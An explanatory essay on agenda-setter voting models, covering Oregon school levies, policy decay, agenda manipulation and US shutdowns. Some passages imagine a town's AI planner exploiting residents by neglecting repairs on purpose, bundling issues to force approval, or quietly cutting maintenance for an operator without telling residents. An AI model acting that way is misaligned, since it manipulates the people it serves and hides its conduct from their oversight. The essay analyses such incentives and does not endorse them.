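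By late September 1987, in the safety net's first autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 pupils, were operating on it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Local votes had closed schools nine times since 1976. Now schools stayed open after a no vote, but with fewer services, and critics had begun to call the amendment a "safety noose." In La Grande, voters turned down a $500,000 levy, and the district eliminated all after-school activities and left teaching jobs unfilled. Students walked out of class the next day.

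Gresham's superintendent complained that the safety net had given communities "a false sense of security." A drafter who had lost a useful threat would say that, but so would an honest official who was short of money. The evidence that voters gained protection from their school boards does not show whether children got a better education, because pupils could not vote and the setter model counts only voters' preferences.

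Hillsboro also shows that a drafter can keep some influence over a default it does not set. The district began the school year on August 31 without school buses, and parents called it "blackmail." Two weeks later, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy anyway, and the district cut 50 teachers and dropped sports. The amendment determined how much money the district would have after a rejection, but the district decided what to cut and when. A drafter that wanted a yes vote could start with the services people would miss most. The parents' suspicion is hard to prove or disprove, though, because a district that only needed to save money might also have started with the buses.

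The wording of the safety net also mattered. It carried forward the last levy voters had approved, which is not always the same as last year's spending. Gresham and Oregon City had used supplementary funds to keep their levies down the year before, when there was no safety net. This left them with unusually low defaults, so they were hit especially hard when voters rejected their 1987 levies.

Mathis reported that the number of districts on the net had risen to 48 by May 1989. Josephine County, a 900-square-mile district in the timber country of the southwest, was one of the worst off. It had $800,000 less in revenue than two years earlier, had laid off 65 employees, and had no physical education, music or art teachers. For a time it had stopped all bus service for its 5,600 students.

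The safety net may not explain everything that happened after 1987. It applied statewide from a single date, so its effects could be confused with those of anything else that changed in Oregon around then. The state's economy had been sluggish, and voters had been resisting school taxes for some time, as the May 1984 results show. A majority of Oregonians had just voted for the safety net, and people who wanted a less threatening default may also have been getting tired of large budgets.

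The safety net also made the default easier to understand. After 1987, a resident only needed to know that the old levy would continue, whereas before she needed to know the district's tax base, its state aid, and how little money a school could open on. If Oregonians had been overlooking state aid, some of the drafters' loss could have come from voters understanding the default better, and the rest from the default itself improving. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the two effects.

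In the setter model, making last year's budget the default can also lock in a budget larger than the voter wants. Suppose the bus town's drafter used a default of $60 to get a voter who wants $100 to approve $140. If the town then makes last year's budget the default, she can safely reject any increase, but she can't get back to $100 because the drafter won't propose a cut. Oregon's safety net could likewise have protected voters from the next large request while preserving increases won through earlier threats.

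In May 1989 the state proposed replacing the outdated tax bases. Under one option, a district that had spent two years on the safety net would have received a base equal to its 1989 levy plus 12.36%, or two years' growth at 6%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Voters rejected the plan by 59% to 41%. It would have raised property taxes in about a third of the districts, and with the safety net in place, residents no longer had to accept a higher default to keep the schools open.

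In November 1990, Oregon voters approved a different measure, which from the following July limited school taxes to a fixed share of a property's value. McNamara's *Oregon* recounts that residents could no longer vote for operating taxes above the limit, so the test can't be repeated there under the old rules. Control of school funding effectively moved to the state, whose share of the money rose from about 30% to about 70% by the end of the decade.

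### School bonds since 1995

The most useful Oregon data are between 36 and 55 years old. Residents in 1971 learned about a school budget from a newspaper, a meeting or a neighbor. Residents today could ask a chatbot how much state aid their district receives, but only if they thought to ask. The findings about what voters fail to notice may therefore be more outdated than the finding that people will pay a great deal to keep a school open.

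More recent research has studied votes on bonds, which districts issue to borrow money for buildings. *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025) covers 7,511 bond elections in 2,684 districts in eight states between 1995 and 2017. About 73% of the bonds passed, and the average one was worth $8,640 per pupil.

The researchers treat the district as the drafter, as Romer and Rosenthal did, but let it choose the contents of a proposal as well as its size. Like the bus town's drafter when it had to guess, the district weighs a larger request against a greater risk of losing. Their estimates suggest that voters and districts only partly agree about what to build. Voters prefer more classroom space, while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. So a drafter's advantage can affect what a proposal pays for, even when the total looks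 reasonable.

The study mainly examines the size of the majority required. States require between 50% and two-thirds, and in 2000 California lowered its requirement for school bonds from two-thirds to 55%. This made the pivotal voter someone more willing to approve a bond. For example, a $275 million bond in California's Fremont Union High School District won 55.71% of the vote in June 2022. It passed by less than a percentage point and would have failed by almost eleven under the old rule.

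The researchers used their model to simulate what would have happened if California had kept the two-thirds rule. Districts would have invested substantially less in buildings, and student achievement would have grown 19% less. House prices would have grown about as much as they did, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra spending was worth its cost to homeowners. The simulated effect on investment was slightly larger than their estimate from comparing California with states that had not changed their rules. The work was still in progress when they presented it in September 2025.

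Unlike the Oregon results, these suggest that voters can benefit when a drafter finds it easier to win. They can't show how much a worse default helps, because rejecting a bond always has the same legal result. The district doesn't borrow the money and keeps its existing buildings, which may be nearly new or have leaking roofs, and which it is responsible for maintaining.

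## How the drafter gains when votes repeat and the default decays

Oregon's safety net carried forward the dollar amount voters had last approved, but prices kept rising, so a district on the net could buy a little less every year. The setter model doesn't capture this decline because it ends after a single vote. In that model, a bus-town resident who already has the $100 plan she wants is safe if a no vote keeps the plan in force, because she can keep rejecting everything else.

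Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, found that the pivotal voter is not safe from the drafter if the policy gets worse with age. They repeat the setter model indefinitely, with the same drafter and pivotal voter each time. A no vote keeps the old policy, which is subject to *decay*, a loss of quality over time that makes everyone worse off. A timetable, for instance, suits a town less well each year as jobs and housing move.

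### Nine votes from $100 to $160

In this model a policy has a position and a quality. People disagree about position, such as how much to spend on buses, but they all want higher quality. Whatever the town spends, everyone prefers a bus network that fits the town to one that doesn't. Quality starts at its maximum and falls by λ (lambda) every year. A new plan restores it, and the researchers assume that restoring it costs nothing.

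The voter's loss from a policy has two parts. She loses α*x*² because of its position, where *x* is the distance from her favorite and α measures how much she dislikes distance. She also loses one point for every point of missing quality. Because the distance is squared, a small departure hardly bothers her and a large one bothers her a lot. The drafter's favorite position lies at a distance π from hers. (Here π is only a label and has nothing to do with circles.)

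Suppose the current plan is at distance *x* and in perfect order. If she votes no, it will lose λ in quality by next year, and her loss will be α*x*² + λ. If she accepts a new plan at distance *y*, her loss will be α*y*². She says yes as long as the new loss is no larger, and the drafter goes as far as she will let it, so the two are equal. Each vote therefore adds λ to α*x*². If the plan began at her favorite position, α*x*² equals λ*t* after *t* years, which gives

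*x*(*t*) = min(√(λ*t*/α), π).

The "min" is there because the drafter stops once it has what it wants.

Now let λ = 1, α = 1 and π = 3, and measure distance in steps of $20. The voter wants $100 and the drafter wants $160, as before. A year of decay bothers the voter as much as a budget that is $20 too high.

| Year | Plan she approves | Her loss | Her loss if she had rejected every plan | Drafter's loss |
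|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | $120 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | $128 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | $140 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | $160 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | $160 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

In year 1 the voter chooses between the $100 plan with an outdated timetable and a $120 plan with a new one. She finds them equally bad, so she accepts the $120 plan. By year 2 that plan is the default, so she will accept one for $128. The drafter reaches $160 in year 9, and from then on it updates the plan without asking for more money.

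Residents have now approved all nine plans, and the buses have never run on an outdated timetable. The pivotal voter still wants $100, so the approvals don't show that the town has come round to the drafter's view. In each of the nine years she is exactly as badly off as if nobody had ever updated the plan. The threat of decay alone has let the drafter keep the whole benefit of the repairs.

The plan moves $20 in the first year and only about $3 in the ninth, because each further dollar bothers her more than the last. Reaching the drafter's $160 takes απ²/λ years, which is nine here. It would take four and a half years if the plan decayed twice as fast, and 18 if she disliked distance from her preferred amount twice as much. If every extra dollar bothered her equally, as in the earlier examples, the plan would move $20 every year and reach $160 in year 3.

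Callander and Martin call this path extreme and do not offer it as a description of real politics. It could happen only if the drafter kept its monopoly for nine years, repairs were free, and nobody else could propose them. A real town has to pay for new buses, so some of the increase from $100 to $160 might be needed to keep the service going, and residents would have a hard time working out how much.

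### Why she can't win by refusing

A voter who thinks ahead will see that a yes this year makes next year's default worse for her. Suppose she votes no in year 1 to avoid this. She has the $100 plan with a stale timetable for the year and loses one point, as she would have under the $120 plan. In year 2, another no would leave her with a plan two years out of date and a loss of two points, so she will accept $128, just as she would have if she had voted yes in year 1. Callander and Martin prove that a far-sighted voter follows exactly the same path as a short-sighted one if, as here, each point of lost quality hurts as much as the one before. The drafter gets its way sooner if neglect hurts more the longer it lasts, as when old buses start breaking down, and later if people get used to bad service.

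She could also try to get a better deal by threatening to reject every plan until the drafter settles for $110. Refusing leaves her no worse off than accepting, but if she had rejected everything, the drafter's loss in year 4 would be 13 instead of 1.

By year 9, she loses nine points a year under the neglected $100 plan, as much as she would under the $160 plan. After that, the neglected plan keeps getting worse while the $160 plan does not, so she will give in. The drafter can predict this and make an offer just before year 9 that she is sure to accept. Her threat to keep rejecting offers therefore fails a moment earlier too, and by the same reasoning it fails all the way back to the start.

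This reasoning assumes a voter who can't commit in advance to rejecting a draft and never votes in anger. Many students in the laboratory games rejected offers that would have left them better off, and a town that sometimes did the same would slow the drafter's gains. If the voter could make that commitment credibly, the drafter would concede a lot to avoid a rejection.

If the drafter and the voter each discount the future by about 10% a year, both would be better off with a plan fixed at $148 and kept up to date forever. She would pay more than she likes in the early years but avoid the later increases. But once she had agreed to $148, the drafter could use the next year's decay to ask for $152. She expects this, so she won't agree to the deal.

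Foresight can even lead her to reject a good plan. Suppose a new network cost $120 and ran so well that she preferred it to the $100 plan in perfect order. A short-sighted voter would accept it immediately, but a far-sighted one will reject it at first, because the drafter's next request will start from $120 once the extra quality has worn off. Meanwhile, the town goes without an improvement that everyone wants.

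### Who notices the decay

So far, the default has decayed on a predictable schedule that everyone can see. If it decays at random times instead, the plan moves irregularly but still ends up at the drafter's ideal. Who sees the decay first matters more than whether it is random.

Callander and Martin mostly study the case in which the voter knows more than the drafter about how far the default has decayed. Their example is a US president, whose agencies notice problems early, facing a Congress that writes the bills. Because the drafter doesn't know how much the voter would give up, it sometimes asks for too much. The voter rejects the plan when little has gone wrong and accepts it when a lot has, so a sudden crisis gets a quick response while a slow problem can go unaddressed for years. The voter does at least as well as she would if both sides knew everything, though the drafter still gets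 its ideal policy in the end.

Residents lose this protection if the drafter sees the decay first. They can't take a large request as a sign of serious trouble, because the drafter would then make large requests even when hardly anything was wrong. In equilibrium, the drafter makes the same request whatever it has seen, residents accept, and the plan moves steadily toward the drafter's ideal. The town's AI would usually see the decay first because it has the maintenance records for the whole network.

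### Decay and drift

Some policies change with time in ways that help one group and hurt another. Political scientists call this *drift*. A minimum wage fixed in dollars loses value as prices rise, which hurts low-paid workers and saves their employers money. The employers' representatives like the change and won't agree to a repair, so the eroded wage stays.

Callander and Martin contrast this with the arrival of the car. Early in the 20th century, cars killed thousands of children in cities whose traffic rules predated the car. Everyone agreed that new rules were needed, which gave power to whoever could shape them, and cities adopted rules that favored drivers over pedestrians.

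Drift can also help a drafter, but only in one direction. If inflation cuts the real value of the town's $100 budget to $90, the pivotal voter wants some of it back, and under the setter model a drafter who wants $160 can offer her $110. If drift instead raises the budget from $130 to $135, she would like to reverse the increase, but the drafter won't propose that. Decay, by contrast, gives the drafter an opening whatever the current policy is.

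Many real changes hurt some voters and help others. Oregon's old tax bases, for example, did not keep up with rising costs, which was bad for parents but welcome to residents who wanted lower taxes.

### When a no vote costs the drafter its job

In both the setter model and the decay model, the drafter keeps the right to draft however often it loses. In Callander and Martin's *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025), the drafter can lose that right. Two parties share power, and one drafts plans that the other can reject. If the second party rejects a plan, the decay stays, voters blame the party in charge, and the right to draft can pass to the other party. Callander and Martin focus on the case in which a rejection always transfers that right.

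Rejecting a plan now brings a reward, so the drafter often has to make concessions to get a repair approved instead of pulling policy its own way. The researchers solved the model on a computer for one set of values, with decay averaging one point per period and the parties' ideals one unit apart. A drafter whose policy was already at its own ideal had to concede in more than 94% of cases, though most of these concessions were small. When a lot of decay arrived at once, refusing was too damaging for the other party, and policy jumped back toward the drafter. Over the long run, the drafter still benefited from its power to draft.

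Sometimes the parties fail to agree on a repair that would help them both. This happens when the policy already suits the opposition and little has gone wrong, because the drafter can then offer the opposition nothing worth as much as the drafting power. The opposition blocks the repair and takes over the drafting.

Callander and Martin's main illustration is the US border bill of 2024. President Biden had accepted several long-standing Republican demands, including tighter limits on asylum claims. Donald Trump, then the presumptive Republican nominee, argued that passing the bill would help Biden win reelection. Senate Republicans blocked it in February, and all but one voted against it in May.

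Residents of the bus town are in a weaker position than an opposition party, because when they reject the AI's plan, the AI still drafts the next one.

### Neglect on purpose

Callander and Martin treat decay as something that happens to a policy. In 2025 they expressly set aside the possibility that a policymaker might cause it, leaving that question to others. Under their formula, though, the drafter would gain by increasing the decay. The drafter needs απ²/λ years to get its way, so if it could raise λ from 1 to 3, it would move the town from $100 to $160 in three years instead of nine. At λ = 9 it would need one vote. The drafter would never suffer the damage it was threatening, because residents approve each repair before the decay arrives.

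The drafter can gain from the decay without causing it, as long as nobody else can make repairs. Callander and Martin suggest that this helps explain why Congress burdens federal agencies with rigid procedures. If an agency could adapt a policy on its own, Congress would have less to bargain over. In the town, the AI would lose much of its leverage if the depot manager could change the timetable without a vote.

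A drafter can also gain by waiting. In one extension of the model, the drafter loses something each time it makes a proposal, so it lets the default decay further and then asks for more. If that loss is large enough, it makes only one proposal before reaching its ideal, and residents live with bad service until then.

The drafter may also wait for different voters. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study a drafter who knows that today's agreement will be tomorrow's default and that the person with the veto may change. If next year's pivotal voter is likely to want more change, the drafter may hold back this year, because a modest improvement now would make that voter less eager for change later. They give the example of left-wing Labour politicians who wanted to abolish the British House of Lords. In 1969 these politicians helped defeat a plan to reform it, fearing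 that a reformed chamber would last longer.

Waiting for the default to decay can fail. Callander's example in Waikar (2017), *Why Politicians Have Incentives to Let Outdated Policies Linger*, is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Most politicians agreed that the law needed fixes, and Callander suggested that Republicans had left its problems alone to move health policy to the right. By June 2017 this had not worked, partly because factions within the party wanted different replacements, whereas the drafter in the model has no factions.

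*A theory of policy sabotage* (Hirsch and Kastellec, 2022) shows that a politician's opponent can gain from sabotaging a policy even when everyone can see it. In the model, voters don't know whether the politician in office is competent, and they learn from whether the politician's policies succeed. An opponent can make a policy fail. If voters know that the opponent did it, they don't blame the politician, but they also never find out whether the policy would have succeeded.

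This matters most for a somewhat unpopular politician, whom voters would replace unless a success changed their minds. If the saboteur knows more than the voters about the politician's ability, sabotage can improve the politician's reputation, because voters suspect that saboteurs mainly target capable politicians. The saboteur may go ahead anyway, since a visible success would have helped the politician more.

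Hirsch and Kastellec's saboteur wants to change who holds office, while a drafter wants a yes vote, so the comparison is loose. But a similar problem could arise in the town. If the AI wanted to replace the old network and held back repairs, residents might see exactly what it was doing and still have to choose between the old network and the new plan without knowing how well the old one would have run with proper repairs.

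Neglect is harder to deal with when it is secret. *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, by Heo and Wirsching, models public employees who dislike a reform and can quietly work less hard after it starts. Voters see bad service and can't tell whether to blame the reform or the staff. The staff gain most when voters are undecided, since bad service won't change the mind of anyone who is already sure.

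One of their cases was the recall election of San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin, whom the police strongly opposed. Residents complained that officers weren't responding to crimes and were blaming Boudin's reluctance to prosecute. Boudin said that body cameras had recorded officers telling victims that nothing could be done and reminding them to vote in the recall. Voters removed him by a wide margin, and research that Heo and Wirsching cited found that the police then made noticeably more stops and arrests.

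The timing fits deliberate neglect but doesn't prove it. Officers may also have thought arrests more worthwhile once they expected a new district attorney to press charges. The police had no proposal of their own on the ballot, so the case shows only that the people who run a service may be able to make voters unhappy with it at a useful moment. In *Dynamic Policy Sabotage*, a theoretical paper, Gieczewski and Li (2020) conclude that an opposition party works harder to sabotage a moderately popular policy as the next election gets closer.

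A drafter might also neglect a service because someone told it to. *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes federal agencies that try to end programs they are supposed to run, and argues that they do so because presidents ask them to. Presidents find this easier than getting a repeal through Congress. An AI system that both drafted the plans and scheduled the repairs could do the same for an operator. The operator would not have to tell residents, who would see only that the maintenance budget had run short.

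### Three votes before the deadline

Decay gives the drafter new leverage each year. Without it, extra votes may or may not help. Suppose the town can vote several times before the new plan takes effect on July 1. Each plan that passes becomes the default for the next vote, and only the last one takes effect. If the town is voting on a single number, extra votes gain the drafter nothing. From a default of $60, the drafter can get $140 in one vote, and a voter who wants $100 will never then approve anything higher.

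A plan with more parts can have a very different result. Suppose the town has $90,000 to divide among three neighborhoods of equal size, North, Hill and Harbor, and the default gives each $30,000. The drafter wants the money for a new depot. It needs two of the three neighborhoods to approve its plan, and it can offer each of those two a little more than the current default, in whole thousands of dollars.

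| | North | Hill | Harbor | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting default | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| After vote 1 | $31,000 | $31,000 | $0 | $28,000 |
| After vote 2 | $32,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $57,000 |
| After vote 3 | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $87,000 |

If residents look only at the vote in front of them, two neighborhoods gain from each plan, so it passes. Thinking ahead doesn't prevent this. Suppose everyone knows there will be three votes. If the first plan fails, the drafter has two votes left, which is enough to reach the third row, where Hill has nothing and Harbor has $1,000. If it passes, they will end in the last row, where each has $1,000 more. Hill and Harbor therefore vote yes all three times, although the first plan gives Harbor nothing. The three neighborhoods could agree to reject everything and keep their $30,000 each, but before the last vote the drafter can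 offer any two of them $31,000 each.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. They call a problem *manipulable* if, for every outcome except the drafter's favorite, there is another outcome that both the drafter and a majority prefer to it. If the problem is manipulable and there are enough rounds of voting, the drafter gets its favorite outcome, or something very close to it, whatever the first default was, even though voters foresee what will follow and the drafter can't commit to its later proposals. If the problem is not manipulable, some defaults will keep the drafter from getting its favorite.

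A policy that consists of a single number is manipulable only if the drafter already wants what the median voter wants. Problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable, even if the voters broadly agree and the drafter wants something far from what any of them want. Adding money that the drafter can move between groups makes any problem manipulable, unless a single voter has a veto. With such transfers, three rounds of voting are enough under any rule that requires a majority of two-thirds or less.

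A drafter whose question concerns a single number therefore has a reason to bundle it with others, including matters the town has already settled. A real transport plan covers routes, hours, fares and taxes, so the limits in the earlier examples protect the bus town only if it votes on spending alone.

These results assume voters who calculate perfectly and a drafter that knows what all of them want. In practice, Hill would probably not help empty North's account for the sake of $1,000.

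The result also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which voters can always reconsider and the drafter has much less power. If the last vote is known in advance, the drafter can always finish with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It does best with a moderate number of votes, rather than one vote or no limit, so it gains by setting a deadline where there is no natural one.

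### Trying again after a defeat

All of these drafters know what voters will accept. A drafter that has to guess may be allowed to come back with a smaller request after a defeat. This doesn't always help the drafter, because voters who expect a better offer have a reason to reject the present one. Economists know a version of this as the Coase conjecture. If customers expect a seller of durable goods to cut the price soon, they wait, so even a monopolist can't charge much.

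In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) works out when the same thing happens in votes on policy. Suppose the default is no extra bus spending. If the town's need is high, the pivotal voter would accept at most $100 extra, and her favorite amount is $50. If the need is low, she would accept at most $60. The drafter doesn't know which is true but thinks there is an 80% chance that the need is high. With only one vote, it should ask for $100, which gets it $80 on average. If it can try again after a defeat, a voter who knows the need is high will reject $100, because she expects the drafter to come down soon to $60, which is closer to her favorite than anything higher. The drafter then gets $60, which is $20 less than it would average with a single vote.

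Now suppose that she would accept only $30 if the need were low. When the need is high, her favorite amount is $50, so she would rather accept a little under $70 than hold out for $30. The drafter can therefore start near $70 and fall back to $30 after a defeat. If high need has a 40% chance, this gets the drafter $46 on average, compared with $40 from a single vote. If high need has an 80% chance, it gets $62, compared with $80.

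A second try helps the drafter when it is pessimistic and the possible answers are far apart. Voters in this model dislike too little as well as too much, whereas a shopper always prefers to pay less.

Voters can be worse off when there are many of them. If several have equally reliable private information about the need, and at least two must vote yes, there is an equilibrium in which the drafter does nearly as well as if it knew the truth. Each of two voters might prefer to reject a large plan so that the drafter thinks the need is low, but each expects the other to vote yes, and a single no would only delay the same plan. Requiring a larger majority can also help the drafter. It lowers the drafter's fallback offer, so voters who want a fairly large budget gain less by waiting. Evdokimov calculates the best the drafter could do, and the model has other equilibria in which the drafter does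 worse.

The Oregon evidence only partly supports this, since most districts that lost a vote proposed nearly the same budget again. Evdokimov's voters can also wait longer than real ones. The old policy stays in force while they wait, and the main results apply to people who lose almost nothing from a delay. That could be true of a bus-town resident in May, but if her buses stop on July 1, she would risk losing service if she held out for a better offer in late June.

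## Defaults that end a policy: shutdowns and sunset clauses

The levy that lapses on June 30 gives the bus town a *shutdown default*, a rule under which rejection stops a service or its funding. Many Oregon school districts had a similar default until 1987. The best-known case is the US federal government, parts of which close when Congress and the president fail to agree on funding in time. That outcome comes from an attorney general's 1980 legal opinion about a much older law, and Congress never voted for it specifically.

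### How US law came to require closures

The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only after Congress has appropriated it, or set it aside by law for a purpose. The 19th-century Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. Taken literally, the act would seem to stop an agency's work on the day its money runs out, but for about a century hardly anyone read it that way. During a funding gap, most managers kept their agencies open and put off nonessential work. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in March 1981 that they believed Congress didn't want agencies to close while it finished its spending bills. Before Jimmy Carter's presidency, no agency had generally shut down over a lapse in funding, according to the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes policy for members of Congress.

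Carter asked his attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, whether employees could lawfully keep working through a gap. Civiletti answered in a Justice Department opinion (1980), dated April 25, that they generally could not. An agency whose appropriation has expired may spend money only on winding itself down. He reasoned that the Act exists so that Congress decides what the government spends money on and how much, and that an agency that carried on without an appropriation would be deciding for itself. He rejected the view of the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, that Congress had never intended agencies to close. Within a week, the Federal Trade Commission, whose funding had lapsed, closed for a day.

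The ruling did not settle who could keep working during a shutdown. In a second Justice Department opinion, dated January 16, 1981, Civiletti made exceptions for work that protects human life or property. Air traffic controllers and prison guards therefore work through a shutdown, without pay until it ends.

For the next 15 years, agencies interpreted the exceptions generously. Frank Reeder, who worked at the White House budget office from 1970 to 1990, told Federal News Network that shutdowns were "fairly 'soft'" and brief until the Clinton administration decided in 1995 to enforce Civiletti's opinion strictly. The second shutdown that winter lasted 21 days.

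The wording of the Act changed little over this period, but a failed budget delayed some purchases in 1975, caused a short, partial shutdown in the 1980s, and closed offices for three weeks in 1995. Congress could end the uncertainty by funding agencies automatically during a funding gap. Several bills would do this, but Congress has not passed any of them.

### Three closures in one fiscal year

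Fiscal year 2026 ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, and Congress missed its deadlines three times.

| Dates | What lost funding | The dispute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Most agencies | Democrats wanted to extend health-insurance subsidies that were about to expire | Democrats got a promise of a Senate vote on the subsidies, which failed, and a reversal of layoffs |
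| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Agencies covered by six unfinished spending bills | Funding for the Department of Homeland Security | Congress funded every agency except Homeland Security for the full year |
| February 14 to April 30, 2026 | Homeland Security | Immigration enforcement | Congress renewed the department's funding |

The first closure lasted 43 days, then a record. During it, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that most of the activity lost in a six-week closure would return once agencies reopened and paid their staff, but that about $11 billion in output would never be recovered.

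NTU, a group that lobbies for lower taxes, says in *The Senate CR and the Shutdown Threat* (2026) that parts of the government were closed for 161 days of the fiscal year, or 44% of it. That looks too high, because the 43 days in the autumn and the two closures of 2026, as dated in Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), add up to a little over 120 days.

### Why the side that minds less has the advantage

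In a congressional budget fight, unlike in the setter model, both parties can reject offers, make new ones and wait, so the result depends on who gives up first.

Suppose two parties disagree about one provision, and winning is worth 20 points to each. The first party loses 2 points for each week of a closure, and the second loses 5. The first would hold out for up to ten weeks before its losses exceeded the value of winning, and the second for only four. If both know this, the second party gives in before the closure starts, because it would lose anyway. A rule that threatens closure can therefore shape every budget, even in years when nothing closes. Closures happen when one party misjudges the other's patience, or when a party's leaders want their supporters to see them fight.

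How much a shutdown hurts a party has little to do with how much it hurts the country. It hurts a party more if its voters depend on federal services or if it expects the public to blame it. Officials who run the agencies can also affect the harm, since they decide much of what stops and when, as Hillsboro's school district did when it began the year without buses.

In the autumn of 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress but needed some Democratic votes in the Senate to fund the government. During the shutdown, the administration announced about 4,000 layoffs, and on November 1 it let food aid lapse for about 42 million people. Officials said the law gave them no money for it, while federal judges ordered them to use reserves. The administration also cut flights at 40 large airports because unpaid air traffic controllers were missing work. On November 9,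 eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with the Republicans to reopen the government. One of them, the independent senator Angus King, argued that the standoff had only given President Trump more power.

The Homeland Security closure also gave Democrats little leverage to restrain immigration enforcement, because the tax and spending law of July 2025 had already set aside about $176 billion for immigration and the border. The closure therefore mainly disrupted the department's other work. In March, hundreds of airport security screeners were quitting or working without pay, and Trump sent immigration agents to the airports.

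A party that loses the bargain can still do well with voters. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, although voters had plenty of other reasons to want a change. The bargaining advantage can also shift with the election calendar, because a governing party has more to fear from closed offices in October of an election year than in the following spring. In July 2026 the House passed a plain stopgap, which would continue existing funding until December 4. The Senate's draft, released on August 2, ran until December 11 and would also have blocked the White House's new rules on federal grants for as long as it lasted. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee, presented the block as a win. NTU complained that Democrats were using "the credible threat of a pre-election shutdown," and the threat probably was credible.

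The stopgap that Congress eventually passed expires on December 11, 2026. By the end of November, Congress had not completed the 12 annual spending bills, and Trapnell reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. The White House wanted extra money for wildfire fighting and defense, including its Golden Dome missile shield. Four senators from the Democratic caucus said on November 12 that they would not accept a short-term deal unless it barred spending on the war with Iran. Their threat is weaker because Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, did not support forcing a shutdown. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026.

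### The case for a harsh default

Defenders of shutdown rules usually argue that lawmakers may work harder to avoid a closure because it is so unpleasant. The American states offer a test, because some close their governments when a budget is late and others keep paying their bills. In *Overcoming Fiscal Gridlock*, Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) collected the dates when states adopted their budgets since the early 1960s. They found that late budgets were less common where lateness had worse consequences for lawmakers, including a government shutdown.

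This is decent evidence that the threat of a shutdown helps get budgets passed on time, since it covers many states over more than 40 years. But states chose their own rules, and a state that usually passed its budget on time may have been more willing to adopt a harsh rule. An on-time budget also isn't necessarily a good one. If a legislature passes a governor's budget on June 30 because the parks would close on July 1, that counts as a success in this data and as a win for the drafter in the setter model.

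The rule sometimes fails. Minnesota's government closed for 20 days in July 2011 because the Democratic governor, Mark Dayton, wanted to raise taxes on the highest earners and the Republican legislature refused. Dayton dropped the tax increase and accepted a Republican offer that he had turned down just before the closure.

Facundo Piguillem and Alessandro Riboni argue in *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips* (2021) that a harsh default can reduce overspending. A party in power borrows too much because it enjoys the spending now and the other party may be in office when the debt falls due. If a rule limits spending unless both parties agree to override it, the governing party has to win the opposition's consent by funding things the opposition wants. Each borrowed dollar then buys less of what the governing party wants, so it borrows less. Piguillem and Riboni find that when the parties want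 very different things, the harshest rule, a shutdown, gives the opposition the most bargaining power and keeps debt lowest. When the parties want similar things, a milder rule such as a balanced-budget requirement works better.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a default of zero helps the official who writes the budget because it frightens voters, who can't bargain. In Piguillem and Riboni's model, the default instead threatens the party that wants to spend, and the opposition can ask for something in return for its agreement.

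Spending discipline does not require a shutdown, either. *Spending-Biased Legislators* (2015), an earlier article by Piguillem and Riboni, studies lawmakers who keep putting off cuts. Disagreement can restrain them because the old policy stays in place when they can't agree, so spending increases are harder to pass. The effect can reverse when lawmakers care a good deal about the future, because some leave the responsible choices to others.

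The discipline argument doesn't fit the bus town well. Residents can't demand extra evening buses in exchange for their votes. A harsh default disciplines a drafter only if it also hurts the drafter, and the AI system has no salary to lose and doesn't face reelection. A halt on July 1 wouldn't hurt the system unless its developers had trained it to avoid one.

### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The date might be years away, and until then the clause changes very little. On that date, the default switches overnight from keeping the whole policy to keeping none, or almost none, of it.

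Sunset clauses became popular in the United States in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976 to make state agencies more accountable, scheduling them to expire unless legislators voted to keep them. The next year, President Carter brought a related idea with the same aim, zero-base budgeting, to the federal government. It required agencies to justify every dollar they requested, rather than only the increase over last year's amount.

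Romer and Rosenthal warned in their 1978 article that the reforms could do the opposite. If the agency writes the renewal and the legislature can only accept or reject it, lowering the default to zero makes the agency stronger. If the bus town has a permanent budget of $100 and the pivotal voter wants exactly that, she can reject every increase. A sunset clause would lower the default to zero, and a drafter who wants $160 would get it because she prefers $160 to nothing.

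Sunsets are meant for laws that outlive their usefulness because nobody bothers to repeal them or because someone with power over the agenda blocks repeal. In the setter model, a sunset does remove the power to block repeal, but whether the voter gains depends on how much she wants the policy.

Suppose the present budget is $130, and the drafter wants $160 and keeps every cut off the ballot. If the budget is permanent, it stays at $130 when the voter wants less. If she wants $100, a sunset clause leaves her worse off, because she will accept $160 to keep the service. If she wants only $50, she will accept at most $100, so the sunset saves $30. If she wants no program, it ends under the sunset. A voter with these preferences accepts up to twice the budget she wants rather than lose the program, so a sunset reduces spending only when the present budget is more than twice what she wants.

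Sunsets should work well on programs that most people would happily lose, and badly on essential services that people want to keep but improve. State reviews roughly fit this pattern. Common Cause, a civic group that had campaigned for sunset laws, surveyed about 1,500 reviews in the early 1980s. Nearly one agency in five had ended, about a third had changed, and fewer than half had carried on much as before. Many of those that ended were small or barely active boards, and no state let its prisons or highways expire.

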